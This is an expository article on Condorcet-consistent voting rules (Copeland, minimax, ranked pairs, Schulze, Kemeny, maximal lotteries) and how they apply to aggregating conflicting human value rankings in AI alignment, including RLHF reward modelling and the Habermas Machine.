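# Condorcet-consistent voting methods for combining conflicting value rankings in AI alignment

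## Conflicting value rankings and the idea of a majority winner

A Condorcet-consistent voting method combines several rankings of the same options and picks the option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, and most of the theory developed around elections and committees. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, have recently started using it too. They need a way to combine rankings because people disagree about how an AI system should behave, and the system must still act when they do.

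For *CoVal*, a dataset from OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries what a chatbot should do with contested requests. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several wives, in rural Senegal. The criteria that drew positive ratings included leaving out religious commentary unless the user asked for it and bringing in the Islamic background to the practice, but no single answer can do both. In an earlier report on the same participants, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some disagreements reveal trade-offs "where no single default will satisfy everyone". OpenAI also lets users adjust a model's manner, which helps somewhat, but the model still needs a single default, and many users never change it.

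### Who the voters are

Here, a voter is any source of a ranking, and an option is anything a voter ranks, whether a value, a principle, a model response or an action. Three kinds of voter appear in the alignment literature.

Some voters are citizens judging principles. The Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that in June 2023, 1,000 demographically representative Americans gave their priorities for making AI safe for the public by choosing between pairs of statements, as part of the Collective Intelligence Project's work of the same name. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) instead had 1,002 US adults vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements that might go into a constitution, a written set of principles for training a language model. They cast 38,252 votes. Such votes give only part of a ranking. Someone who accepts one statement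 and rejects another presumably ranks the first above the second, but accepting both doesn't show which they prefer.

Others are annotators, whom a developer recruits to judge a model's responses. Each OpenAI participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. Annotators rank behaviour and rarely values themselves, though values drive many of the rankings. Hitzig and colleagues give neutrality versus guidance and empathy versus directness as typical conflicts.

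A person unsure whether utilitarianism or some theory of rights is correct can also treat each moral theory as a voter, weighted by credence, the probability the person assigns to the theory being true. A theory with a credence of 60 per cent gets 60 of every 100 votes. Written principles can be voters too. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) model helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as voters, each of which prefers whichever of two responses better fits the principle. Other studies may instead treat such values as the options being ranked.

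The arithmetic is the same for all these voters, but it doesn't determine whether their majorities deserve to win, because 600 citizens out of 1,000 have a political claim that a credence of 60 per cent does not.

### Two ways to pick a winner

A profile is a list of rankings, one for each voter. For any two options x and y, the majority margin of x over y is the number (or share) of voters who prefer x to y, minus the number (or share) who prefer y to x. If the margin is positive, x beats y. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option, and a rule is Condorcet-consistent if it selects the Condorcet winner in every profile that has one. The definition does not restrict what the rule selects in profiles without a Condorcet winner.

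The main alternative to Condorcet methods is the Borda count. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, so with n options, their first choice gets n − 1 points, their second gets n − 2, and their last gets 0. The option with the most points wins.

Suppose five people rank three values by which one an assistant should favour when they clash. Two rank honesty first, autonomy second and kindness third. The other three rank kindness first, honesty second and autonomy third.

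| Comparison | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness over honesty | 3 to 2 | +1 |
| Kindness over autonomy | 3 to 2 | +1 |
| Honesty over autonomy | 5 to 0 | +5 |

Kindness beats each of the other two values, so it is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count instead selects honesty, which gets 2 points from each of the first two voters and 1 from each of the other three, for a total of 7. Kindness gets 2 points from each of those three and none from the first two, for a total of 6. Autonomy gets a total of 2.

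The two rules part because they use the same table differently. An option's Borda score equals all the votes it collects across its head-to-head contests: honesty has 2 against kindness and 5 against autonomy, while kindness has 3 and 3. With V voters and n options the score can also come straight from the margins:

Borda score of x = ½ × [V(n − 1) + the sum of x's margins over the other options]

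That is ½ × (10 − 1 + 5) = 7 for honesty. Honesty's entire lead comes from its landslide over autonomy, an option no one was going to pick. A Condorcet-consistent rule depends only on which option wins each contest, so the landslide counts the same as a one-vote win.

Neither answer is obviously better. Three of the five people put kindness first and would vote to change an assistant that favoured honesty. But two people put kindness last and nobody puts honesty last, so anyone who wants a value the whole group can accept has a reason to prefer the Borda result.

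Borda counts are also used under other descriptions. Hitzig and colleagues create a single crowd ranking of responses by averaging the positions that annotators gave each one, which produces the same order as Borda points.

Ramon Llull proposed pairwise majority voting in the Middle Ages, and Nicolas Cusanus proposed a variant of the Borda count, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. The modern debate over the two methods began in France in the 1780s between Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed his method in 1781. Condorcet's 1785 essay gives an example with 81 voters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reproduces. Option A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, yet B wins the Borda count by 109 to 101. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, B has 39 and 31, and each comes last 11 times. A points system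 can therefore rank A above B only if it gives more points for second place than for first. If A ought to win, the example is an objection to every method that awards fixed points by rank. Borda's defenders do not accept that A ought to win, and the dispute is still open.

### When majorities form a cycle

Condorcet also found the main difficulty with his own proposal. Take three voters whose rankings are rotations of one another:

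- honesty, autonomy, kindness
- autonomy, kindness, honesty
- kindness, honesty, autonomy

Honesty beats autonomy by 2 to 1, autonomy beats kindness by 2 to 1, and kindness beats honesty by 2 to 1. This is a majority cycle. Each voter has a coherent ranking, but the majority preferences do not form one, and there is no Condorcet winner. Whichever value the assistant favours, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative. The Borda count does not pick a winner either, because each value scores 3.

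How often cycles arise depends on how opinions are spread. If every possible profile is equally likely, cycles become more common as the numbers of voters and options grow. Real opinions are rarely that disorderly, and even small systematic departures from this assumption can make cycles much rarer. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur when the options lie along a line, say from the most permissive assistant to the most cautious, and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is then the Condorcet winner. Preferences about how cautious an assistant should be might fit this pattern, but honesty, autonomy and kindness have no obvious order along a line.

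When a cycle occurs, the winner can depend entirely on the choice of rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, a Condorcet-consistent rule that here discards the narrowest of the three majorities, elects B.

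### Arrow's theorem

For a long time the study of voting proceeded one method at a time. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow turned the question round. He wrote down conditions that a good method might have to meet and asked which methods met them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five, which in plain words are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any profile, whatever the voters happen to prefer.
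- Social ordering: the rule always returns a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the rule ranks x against y depends only on how the voters rank x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the rule follows whatever everyone else prefers.

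Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Pairwise majority comparison satisfies four of them but violates social ordering, as the rotated rankings show.

The Borda count satisfies social ordering but violates independence. In the five-person example, suppose two of the three people who favour kindness swap honesty and autonomy lower down their lists. Nobody has changed their ranking of kindness against honesty, but honesty drops from 7 points to 5 while kindness stays on 6, so kindness becomes the Borda winner. Methods that repair cycles to produce a full ranking also give up independence. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that any rule using rankings alone must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes. A similar theorem covers rules that choose a single winner instead of a ranking, so they do not avoid the problem.

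Arrow had people's preferences in mind, but his proof doesn't depend on that, so the theorem also applies to conflicting value rankings. Philosophers have applied it to choices made under moral uncertainty. The theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. It doesn't cover rules that can also use the strength of preferences, measured in units comparable between voters.

Researchers disagree about how much this should worry AI developers. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to models trained on human feedback and concludes that no voting rule can align them universally by democratic means. Mishra wants developers to disclose their voting rules and to build systems for narrower groups of users. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, call it naive to infer from such results that democracy by direct public input is untenable,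 because the conditions that matter depend on the decision being made. Their reading fits the mathematics better, since the theorem shows that five conditions conflict but leaves open which of them to relax. Mishra's request for disclosure is reasonable on either reading, because a developer who has to relax a condition can still say which one.

### Where the combining happens in training

Much of the debate concerns one training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, repeating this many thousands of times. Second, the developer fits a reward model, a network that gives each response y a numerical score r(y), so that the scores predict the annotators' choices. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers y to z is 1 /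 (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, which is the language model regarded as a set of probabilities over possible responses. Training rewards the policy according to the reward model's scores and penalises it for moving too far from the starting model.

The second step settles disagreement among annotators. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the usual approach treats conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared truth. That is reasonable when annotators are checking a sum, but when they differ over values, fitting one score per response amounts to holding a vote, which under idealised conditions follows the Borda count. A fully flexible reward model trained on every comparison the original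 five people could make, all equally weighted, would score honesty above kindness, although three of the five prefer kindness. Developers can also combine people's views before any training, when they decide which principles enter a constitution. Huang and colleagues did this by multiplying the agreement rates of different opinion groups, so strong dissent in one group could keep out a statement that most people liked.

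In a textbook election, every voter ranks all the candidates on a short, fixed list. Dai and Fleisig stress that RLHF meets few of these conditions. The possible responses to a prompt are practically unlimited, each annotator sees a few of them, and the reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. A developer who wants the Condorcet winner has to infer most of the majority preferences between pairs of responses from a small sample of comparisons.

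## The case for pairwise majority rules

Suppose a developer gives an assistant default x, but most of the people consulted prefer y. The developer could tell that majority that the minority cares more, that the minority has a right no majority may override, or that x did better than y against some third option. People who wanted y may find none of these reasons convincing. If x is the Condorcet winner, the developer never has to give such an explanation, because no majority prefers any single alternative to x.

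A legal scholar and an economist, Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, make this argument for political elections. Their main example has candidates called Red, Purple and Blue, but it works just as well with three ways for an assistant to handle medical questions. Let 100 people rank them:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Answer freely | Answer with warnings | Refuse |
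| 25 | Answer with warnings | Answer freely | Refuse |
| 30 | Refuse | Answer with warnings | Answer freely |

Answering with warnings beats answering freely by 55 to 45 and beats refusing by 70 to 30. But answering freely has the most first places, so it wins under plurality voting. It also wins an instant runoff, which eliminates answering with warnings first because that option has the fewest first places. Both methods therefore choose a default that 55 people like less than the middle option.

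Foley and Maskin also appeal to a mild form of independence. Suppose the 30 people who favour refusal moved it to the bottom of their lists and changed nothing else. Answering with warnings would then be the first choice of 55 people, and any sensible rule would select it. Since nobody has changed how they rank warnings against free answers, free answers should not have won the original vote either. Refusal is a weak candidate, with 30 first places and no second places, so warnings should win. A Condorcet winner always passes this kind of test, because it still beats every remaining option when losing options are removed. Arrow's full condition is stricter, and Condorcet methods violate it when majorities form a cycle.

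So far, this is not an argument against the Borda count, which also picks warnings, with 125 points to the other options' 115 and 60. Foley and Maskin accept that the Borda count promotes compromise, satisfies a relaxed form of independence, and always has a winner. They prefer Condorcet methods because only those always follow the majority, and because they consider Borda easier to manipulate.

### How far the compromise argument goes

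The warnings option lies between the other two and wins because it is the median voter's favourite, as Black's result predicts. The median voter is rarely an extremist, so Foley and Maskin hope Condorcet elections would weaken political polarisation. They cite Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, where the more moderate Republican, Nick Begich, would have beaten the Democrat Mary Peltola head to head by 46 per cent to 43, and Sarah Palin by a wider margin. Begich had the fewest first-choice votes, so the instant runoff eliminated him and Peltola won.

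However, a Condorcet rule finds a compromise only when no single group makes up a majority. If 51 of the 100 people put "answer freely" first, it becomes the Condorcet winner, even if the other 49 strongly dislike it. The winner may also have little active support. Suppose three people have different favourites but all rank a fourth option second. That option beats each favourite by 2 to 1 without being anyone's first choice. In politics this might mean a candidate with few enthusiastic supporters, and in a chatbot it might mean bland answers.

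Another worry is that a Condorcet winner may not exist, but Foley and Maskin collect evidence that elections almost always have one. There was a Condorcet winner in 183 of 185 American ranked-choice elections between 2002 and 2022 in which nobody had a majority of first places, in 154 of 155 comparable elections in New South Wales, and in all 87 of a set of leadership elections at British organisations, mostly trade unions. They therefore think that, strategic voting aside, it matters little which rule is used when a cycle occurs.

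These figures are reassuring for elections, although none of those elections used a Condorcet method, which might attract different candidates. They are weaker evidence about AI. The voters chose among a few candidates, often arranged from left to right by party, while a developer may have dozens of principles or thousands of possible responses with no such order. Cycles could therefore be more common in AI, and the choice of fallback rule could matter much more than it does in Alaska.

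### Orderings without strengths

Under pairwise majority rules, voters also only have to say which of two options is better, not by how much, so nobody has to decide whether one person's "strongly prefer" equals another's. This influenced the design of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements a divided group can endorse. Its predecessor combined predicted strengths of preference. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) question whether such strengths can be compared across people, and add that the approach may reward participants who exaggerate.

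That is a reason to use rankings instead of ratings, but the Borda count uses rankings too. Condorcet rules have a further advantage in that some need only the direction of each majority. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out that their variant of one such rule, leximax Copeland, requires majority directions and unanimous preferences but not complete rankings. Foley and Maskin would let voters skip the ranking and mark their choice in each pair, as RLHF annotators commonly do already.

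### Rules for choosing when there is a cycle

Condorcet-consistent rules differ only when there is no Condorcet winner. To compare them, suppose 15 people rank four possible defaults:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 6 | D, A, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A, D |
| 4 | C, A, B, D |
| 1 | D, C, A, B |

A beats B by 7 votes (11 to 4), B beats C by 5 (10 to 5), and C beats A by 3 (9 to 6). Seven people rank D first and eight rank it last, so each of the other options beats D by 1 (8 to 7).

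The Copeland rule counts the contests each option wins and subtracts those it loses. A, B and C each win two and lose one, while D loses all three, so A, B and C tie. Copeland is the simplest of these rules, and ties are its main weakness. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Copeland winners are often not unique, and they respond by randomising, which leads to maximal lotteries.

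Minimax, also called the Simpson–Kramer rule, picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. The worst defeats are by 3 votes for A, 7 for B, 5 for C and 1 for D, so minimax picks D, although D loses to every other option and a majority ranks it last. In D's favor, two extra voters who put it first would make it the Condorcet winner, whereas A would need four. And if a developer wants the largest majority with a complaint to be as small as possible, D is the right choice, since at most eight people prefer any one alternative to D, while nine prefer C to A. But narrow majorities prefer each of A, B and C to D, and minimax ignores that.

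The Smith set describes what the group has settled. It is the smallest non-empty set of options in which every member beats every option outside the set. Here it contains A, B and C. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that option. A rule is Smith-consistent if it always chooses from this set.

The uncovered set is sometimes smaller than the Smith set. It contains every option that no other option covers, where one option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. A covers D, because A beats D and D beats nothing. None of A, B and C covers another, so in this profile the uncovered set equals the Smith set. If one of the four people who rank B, C, A, D swaps A and D, then D beats A by 8 to 7 and joins the Smith set, because it is now part of a larger cycle. But C beats both D and A, the only option D beats, so C covers D and the uncovered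 set still excludes it. Either set can contain several options, in which case a developer who needs a single default has to add another rule.

Ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed, builds a ranking out of the majorities, starting with the largest:

1. Accept A over B (margin 7).
2. Accept B over C (margin 5).
3. Reject C over A (margin 3), because it would complete a cycle with the first two.
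4. Accept A, B and C over D (margin 1 each).

The result is A, B, C, D, and A wins.

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) sets out a method that compares chains of majorities. A chain from x to y is a sequence of options, starting with x and ending with y, in which each option beats the next. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin. The strongest chain from A to C runs through B, with margins of 7 and 5, so its strength is 5. The strongest chain from C to A is the direct win, with strength 3. Since 5 is greater than 3, A ranks ahead of C, even though C beat A in the direct vote. A also ranks ahead of B, with chain strengths of 7 to 3, and ahead of D, from which no chains start, so A wins again.

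For each possible ranking of the options, the Kemeny rule counts how many of the voters' pairwise judgements the ranking contradicts. It chooses the ranking with the fewest contradictions, and the top option in that ranking is the Kemeny winner. In this profile, the ranking A > B > C > D contradicts 39 of the 90 pairwise judgements. The two other ways of breaking the cycle, C > A > B > D and B > C > A > D, contradict 41 and 43. Kemeny therefore also selects A.

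These last three rules agree because there is only one cycle and each breaks it at its weakest link. They can differ when there are several overlapping cycles. Foley and Maskin mention a simpler fallback called Black's method, which elects the Borda winner when there is no Condorcet winner. It would also choose A here.

| Rule | Choice in the example | Monotonic | Smith-consistent | Computing cost |
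|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A, B and C tie | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Minimax | D | Yes | No | Low |
| Ranked pairs | A | Yes | Yes | Low, given a fixed way to break ties |
| Schulze | A | Yes | Yes | Low, growing with the cube of the number of options |
| Kemeny | A | Yes | Yes | High for long lists |

A rule is monotonic if moving a winning option up some people's rankings, with everything else unchanged, can never make it lose. All five rules are monotonic, but instant runoff is not. Kemeny can be slow to compute because the number of possible rankings grows quickly, from 24 for four options to about 3.6 million for ten. Some algorithms avoid checking them all, but the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. This hardly matters for ranking ten constitutional principles, though it would for thousands of sampled responses.

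Ranked pairs and Schulze look like the best fit for a developer who uses majority rule for the reason given at the start of this section. They always choose from the Smith set, run quickly and seldom tie when there are many voters. But neither can avoid the problem of cycles. Nine of the 15 people would still prefer C to the winner, A, and the developer could only tell them that larger majorities preferred A to B and B to C.

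### A programme for alignment

After a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, Conitzer and colleagues turned such ideas into a research programme for alignment. They argue for using voting theory in general and don't single out Condorcet rules. They expect this approach to make AI systems fairer, improve accuracy on factual questions by drawing on more people, and win wider acceptance.

The most concrete proposal from Conitzer and colleagues changes how developers collect data for RLHF. In one common setup, a single annotator ranks several responses to a prompt, and the developer breaks the ranking into pairs to train the reward model. Conitzer and colleagues would have a jury rank the same responses, combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule, and train on the collective ranking. If the rule were ranked pairs, the collective ranking would put the jury's Condorcet winner first whenever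 there was one. Each prompt would then need several annotators, which is expensive for a dataset with many thousands of prompts.

Another of their proposals is to hold the vote when a user asks a question. The system would generate many candidate responses, predict how a representative set of people would rate each one, and return the winner of the simulated election. They also suggest treating principles as the voters. Annotators would explain their rankings by citing principles from a fixed list, and the system would learn to rate responses under each principle and then to combine those ratings.

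In 2018 Noothigattu and colleagues described a voting-based system for ethical dilemmas, which Conitzer and colleagues mention as an example of researchers building their own platform to gather people's judgements.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine came closer to practice, because its designers tested it on thousands of people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The groups usually had about five members, and a round went as follows:

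1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the ones to show.
4. The members rank the selected statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
5. The members write criticisms of the winner, the system drafts revised statements, and the group votes again.

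Tessler, Bakker and colleagues say the voting rule stops very similar statements from splitting the vote. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) both identify the rule as the Schulze method. Chooi and colleagues add that each statement shown to the group is the Schulze winner among 16 drafts, and that the members then rank four of these statements.

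To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six. They trained one member of each group as the mediator and promised that person a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. In three other sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the initial winning statement 64 to 68 per cent of the time.

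Tessler, Evans and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, tested the system with parts removed and report that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. This is good evidence for having a vote, but it doesn't show that the Schulze method did better than a Borda count would have, because the test removed the election rather than replacing Schulze with another rule.

The experiments also suggest that statements chosen by a majority rule need not favor the majority. After the first round, the statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and after the criticisms they gave the minority more than its proportional share. The drafting model is meant to write statements everyone can endorse, so the vote is among compromises. If the same rule had been applied directly to the members' raw opinions, it could have returned the majority's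 opinion.

This was an experiment, although one part was a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population. The votes selected statements for small groups and did not set the behaviour of a general-purpose assistant.

### Majority labels in reward models

Developers of deployed models have used something close to a Condorcet rule, apparently without meaning to. When several annotators judge the same pair of responses, a developer can record every vote or only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments record only the majority's choice and discard the split as noise. Discarding the split changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland.

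In the idealised case of a fully flexible reward model and complete data, Bradley–Terry training stops when each response's predicted average win rate matches its average win rate in the labels. A response with a higher win rate therefore gets a higher score. If the labels record every vote, a response's win rate is its share of the votes across all its contests, so the scores follow the Borda order. If the labels record only the majority winner of each contest, the win rate is the share of contests won, and the scores follow the Copeland order.

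For the five people who ranked honesty, autonomy and kindness, recording every vote puts honesty first, as before. Using majority labels puts kindness first, because it wins both its contests, while honesty wins one and autonomy wins none. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use a profile of the same form, with colours instead of values, and call the Borda result counterintuitive.

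Swamy and colleagues earlier compared ordinary reward-model training to finding Copeland winners, which seems to conflict with the Borda result. The two descriptions agree when all the labels for each pair of options favor the same one, as they do after a developer replaces them with the majority label. When the training data preserve split votes, only the Borda description is accurate.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues (2025) with showing that RLHF is Condorcet-consistent when a single annotator judges each pair. But the majority for each pair is then just one person, who may hold a minority view. The result is therefore better evidence that RLHF is consistent with the recorded labels than that it reflects what most people want.

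A developer who wants to use Copeland's method can implement it easily by asking several people about each pair and keeping only the majority choice. A 51 to 49 split then counts as much as a unanimous vote. That is defensible as a principle of majority rule, but a developer who adopted it only to clean up noisy data has probably not considered whether it is right for disputes over values.

### Training losses that imitate Condorcet rules

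A developer could change the loss, the penalty that training minimises, instead of the labels. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces two losses for this purpose, Soft Kemeny and Soft Copeland.

Let Δ be the score of the response an annotator preferred minus the score of the other response. The usual Bradley–Terry loss is log(1 + e^−Δ). If the model has the pair the wrong way round by 5 points, the loss is about 5, and it keeps growing with the size of the mistake. Soft Kemeny replaces it with

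1 / (1 + e^(Δ/τ))

where τ is a small positive number that the developer chooses. This loss is close to 1 whenever the model contradicts the annotator and close to 0 whenever it agrees, however large the gap. Added up over all the comparisons it approximately counts contradictions, and minimising that count is the Kemeny rule. In the five-person example, the order kindness, honesty, autonomy contradicts 4 of the 15 judgements, whereas putting honesty above kindness contradicts 5, so kindness comes first. An and colleagues prove that as τ shrinks to zero, the best-scoring reward model gives a Kemeny ranking, or the nearest to one that the model can represent.

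The flat shape that makes this work also makes training harder. When the model is confidently wrong about a pair, a small change in its scores barely alters the loss, so the gradient is too small to correct the mistake efficiently. The Bradley–Terry loss avoids this problem because its gradient is largest for the worst mistakes.

The case for Soft Copeland is weaker. Its loss is

−tanh[β(1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ)) − ½)] + (λ/2)Δ²

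where β sets how sharply the loss separates wins from defeats and λ penalises large gaps. An and colleagues prove that for any one pair, taken alone, the best gap favours the majority's choice. The Bradley–Terry loss has the same property, and it still produces Borda rankings once many pairs compete for the same scores. Soft Copeland's behaviour across many pairs depends on the settings. With a large β and a negligible λ, the first term is close to −1 for each agreement and +1 for each contradiction, so minimising it again counts contradictions, as Kemeny does. With a large λ the gaps stay small, the first term is nearly a straight line, and the scores follow the Borda order. In neither case does the loss count contests won. The Kemeny version is still Condorcet-consistent, so the name matters less than the settings.

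An and colleagues tested both losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine options, giving each option its own adjustable score rather than training a language model. When they mixed groups with different preferences, the Bradley–Terry loss often failed to select the Condorcet winner, Soft Kemeny always selected it, and Soft Copeland selected it when the majorities were stable. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) discuss mixing different losses to give up some Condorcet consistency for more stable training, which a large model may need.

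A related method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, already ranks AI agents by their results on many tasks. In *Soft condorcet optimization for ranking of general agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) look for the ranking that makes the fewest mistakes in predicting which agent beats which. The voters are tasks and the options are agents, so the method evaluates agents and does not decide how a model should behave.

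### Combining rankings of values

Most of this work ranks responses or statements, and much less of it combines people's rankings of values directly. In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) found only one published algorithm for combining what they call value systems, and its designers had not studied its ethical properties.

Abia Alonso and colleagues define a value system as including both a ranking of values and a score, from −1 to 1, for how an action rates under each value in a given context. Two people may both rank security first, while one thinks it calls for gun control and the other thinks it calls for owning a gun. A Condorcet rule would record that they agree. Alonso and colleagues suggest that developers could split such a value into two, such as public security and personal security, or let people settle on a shared meaning before they vote. Once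 everyone means the same thing by each value, only the rankings need to be combined, and ordinary voting rules can do that.

For that step they discuss a family of rules that look for the ranking closest to everyone's. Each rule measures the distance d from a proposed ranking to each person's ranking and minimises

(d₁^p + d₂^p + … + dₙ^p)^(1/p)

where p is at least 1. If d counts the pairs on which two rankings disagree, p = 1 is the Kemeny rule. As p grows, the people furthest from the result count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off person matters. Abia Alonso and colleagues associate the first setting with utilitarianism and the second with John Rawls, the philosopher who argued for judging institutions by how they treat the worst off.

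The choice of p can change the winner. In the five-person example, the Kemeny ranking puts kindness first, then honesty, then autonomy. This matches three people's rankings exactly and disagrees with the other two on two pairs each. The limiting rule puts honesty first, then kindness, then autonomy, which disagrees with every person on exactly one pair. This reduces the largest disagreement from two pairs to one, but kindness, the Condorcet winner, no longer ranks first.

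## The case for drawing lots when majorities form a cycle

Ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all resolve a cycle by overriding one of its majorities, whose members then have reason to complain. Some researchers think a cycle shows that there is no single winner. They would have the system draw lots, with odds that depend on the majorities.

Drawing lots is easiest to accept for the three voters with rotated rankings. Honesty, autonomy and kindness are in the same position in those rankings, so a rule that picks one must rely on something other than the votes, such as alphabetical order. An even draw gives each voter's favourite the same chance. Most cycles are less symmetrical, so finding the odds takes some calculation.

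### How the majorities set the odds

Suppose 12 people rank the three values:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honesty | Autonomy | Kindness |
| 3 | Autonomy | Kindness | Honesty |
| 5 | Kindness | Honesty | Autonomy |

Honesty beats autonomy by 9 to 3, autonomy beats kindness by 7 to 5, and kindness beats honesty by 8 to 4. As shares of the 12 voters, the margins are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3.

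Now imagine a game in which two players each secretly name a value. The player whose value wins the head-to-head vote collects the margin from the other. Someone who always names kindness will lose to an opponent who names autonomy, so a careful player mixes. The maximin strategy is the mix with the best worst-case expected result, and this mix is the maximal lottery. If p(x) is the probability of option x and m(x, y) is the margin of x over y, a lottery is maximal when, for every option y,

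sum over x of p(x) × m(x, y) ≥ 0

In this example, the lottery has to break even against each value. Breaking even against honesty requires p(autonomy) × 1/2 = p(kindness) × 1/3, and breaking even against autonomy requires p(honesty) × 1/2 = p(kindness) × 1/6. The resulting probabilities are 1/6 for honesty, 1/3 for autonomy and 1/2 for kindness. In any three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

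A maximal lottery always exists because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In any finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, there is an expected result that each player can guarantee by choosing at random with suitable probabilities. Both players here have the same choices and payoffs, so neither has an advantage and that result must be zero. Some lottery therefore at least breaks even against every option. Brandl and Brandt (2026) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that there is only one such lottery if the number of voters is odd and nobody ranks two options equally.

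The rule is Condorcet-consistent. It gives a Condorcet winner a probability of 1, because naming that option never loses the game and any other choice can lose to it. In the earlier example with 15 people and four defaults, the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 1/3, B 1/5, C 7/15 and D 0. C is the most likely result, whereas ranked pairs chose A and minimax chose D.

The lottery gives the developer a better answer to complaints, but only before the draw. At that point, no alternative, fixed or random, has a positive expected majority over the lottery. Once the draw has selected kindness, seven of the 12 people would still prefer autonomy.

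### The conditions that single out maximal lotteries

Germain Kreweras proposed a version of maximal lotteries in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed the rule in 1984. Researchers in several fields have since rediscovered it, sometimes under the name "von Neumann winner". Its main theoretical support is a theorem from 2016, which Brandl and Brandt extended in June 2026 to electorates with finitely many voters. They show that only maximal lotteries satisfy two conditions at once.

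One argument for drawing lots is population-consistency, which requires that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, the two groups together choose it too. For example, if a developer surveys two countries and kindness wins in both, it should also win when the answers are pooled. Condorcet-consistent rules that don't use lotteries can fail this test, even with only three options and at most nine voters.

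The other is composition-consistency, which concerns options so alike that everyone ranks them next to each other. If the survey divided kindness into gentle wording and practical help, the two together would have to keep kindness's probability of 1/2. They would share it as they would in a vote between just those two, so under a maximal lottery the one most people prefer would get the whole 1/2.

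The proof needs each condition. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice, is population-consistent but not composition-consistent. Cubing all the margins before solving the game gives a rule that is composition-consistent but not population-consistent. Brandl and Brandt also prove that no rule without lotteries can combine population-consistency with even a weaker condition on near-identical options.

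The theorem assumes, among other things, that duplicating the whole electorate doesn't change the result and that adding a single voter can settle any tie. It also assumes an unlimited supply of possible options, which fits model responses better than a short list of principles. With a finite supply, other rules can satisfy both of the theorem's main conditions, but anything they choose is still approximately a maximal lottery.

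This argument is more persuasive if the developer cares about consistency between different votes. A developer who runs a single survey on a fixed list of values may never face either situation.

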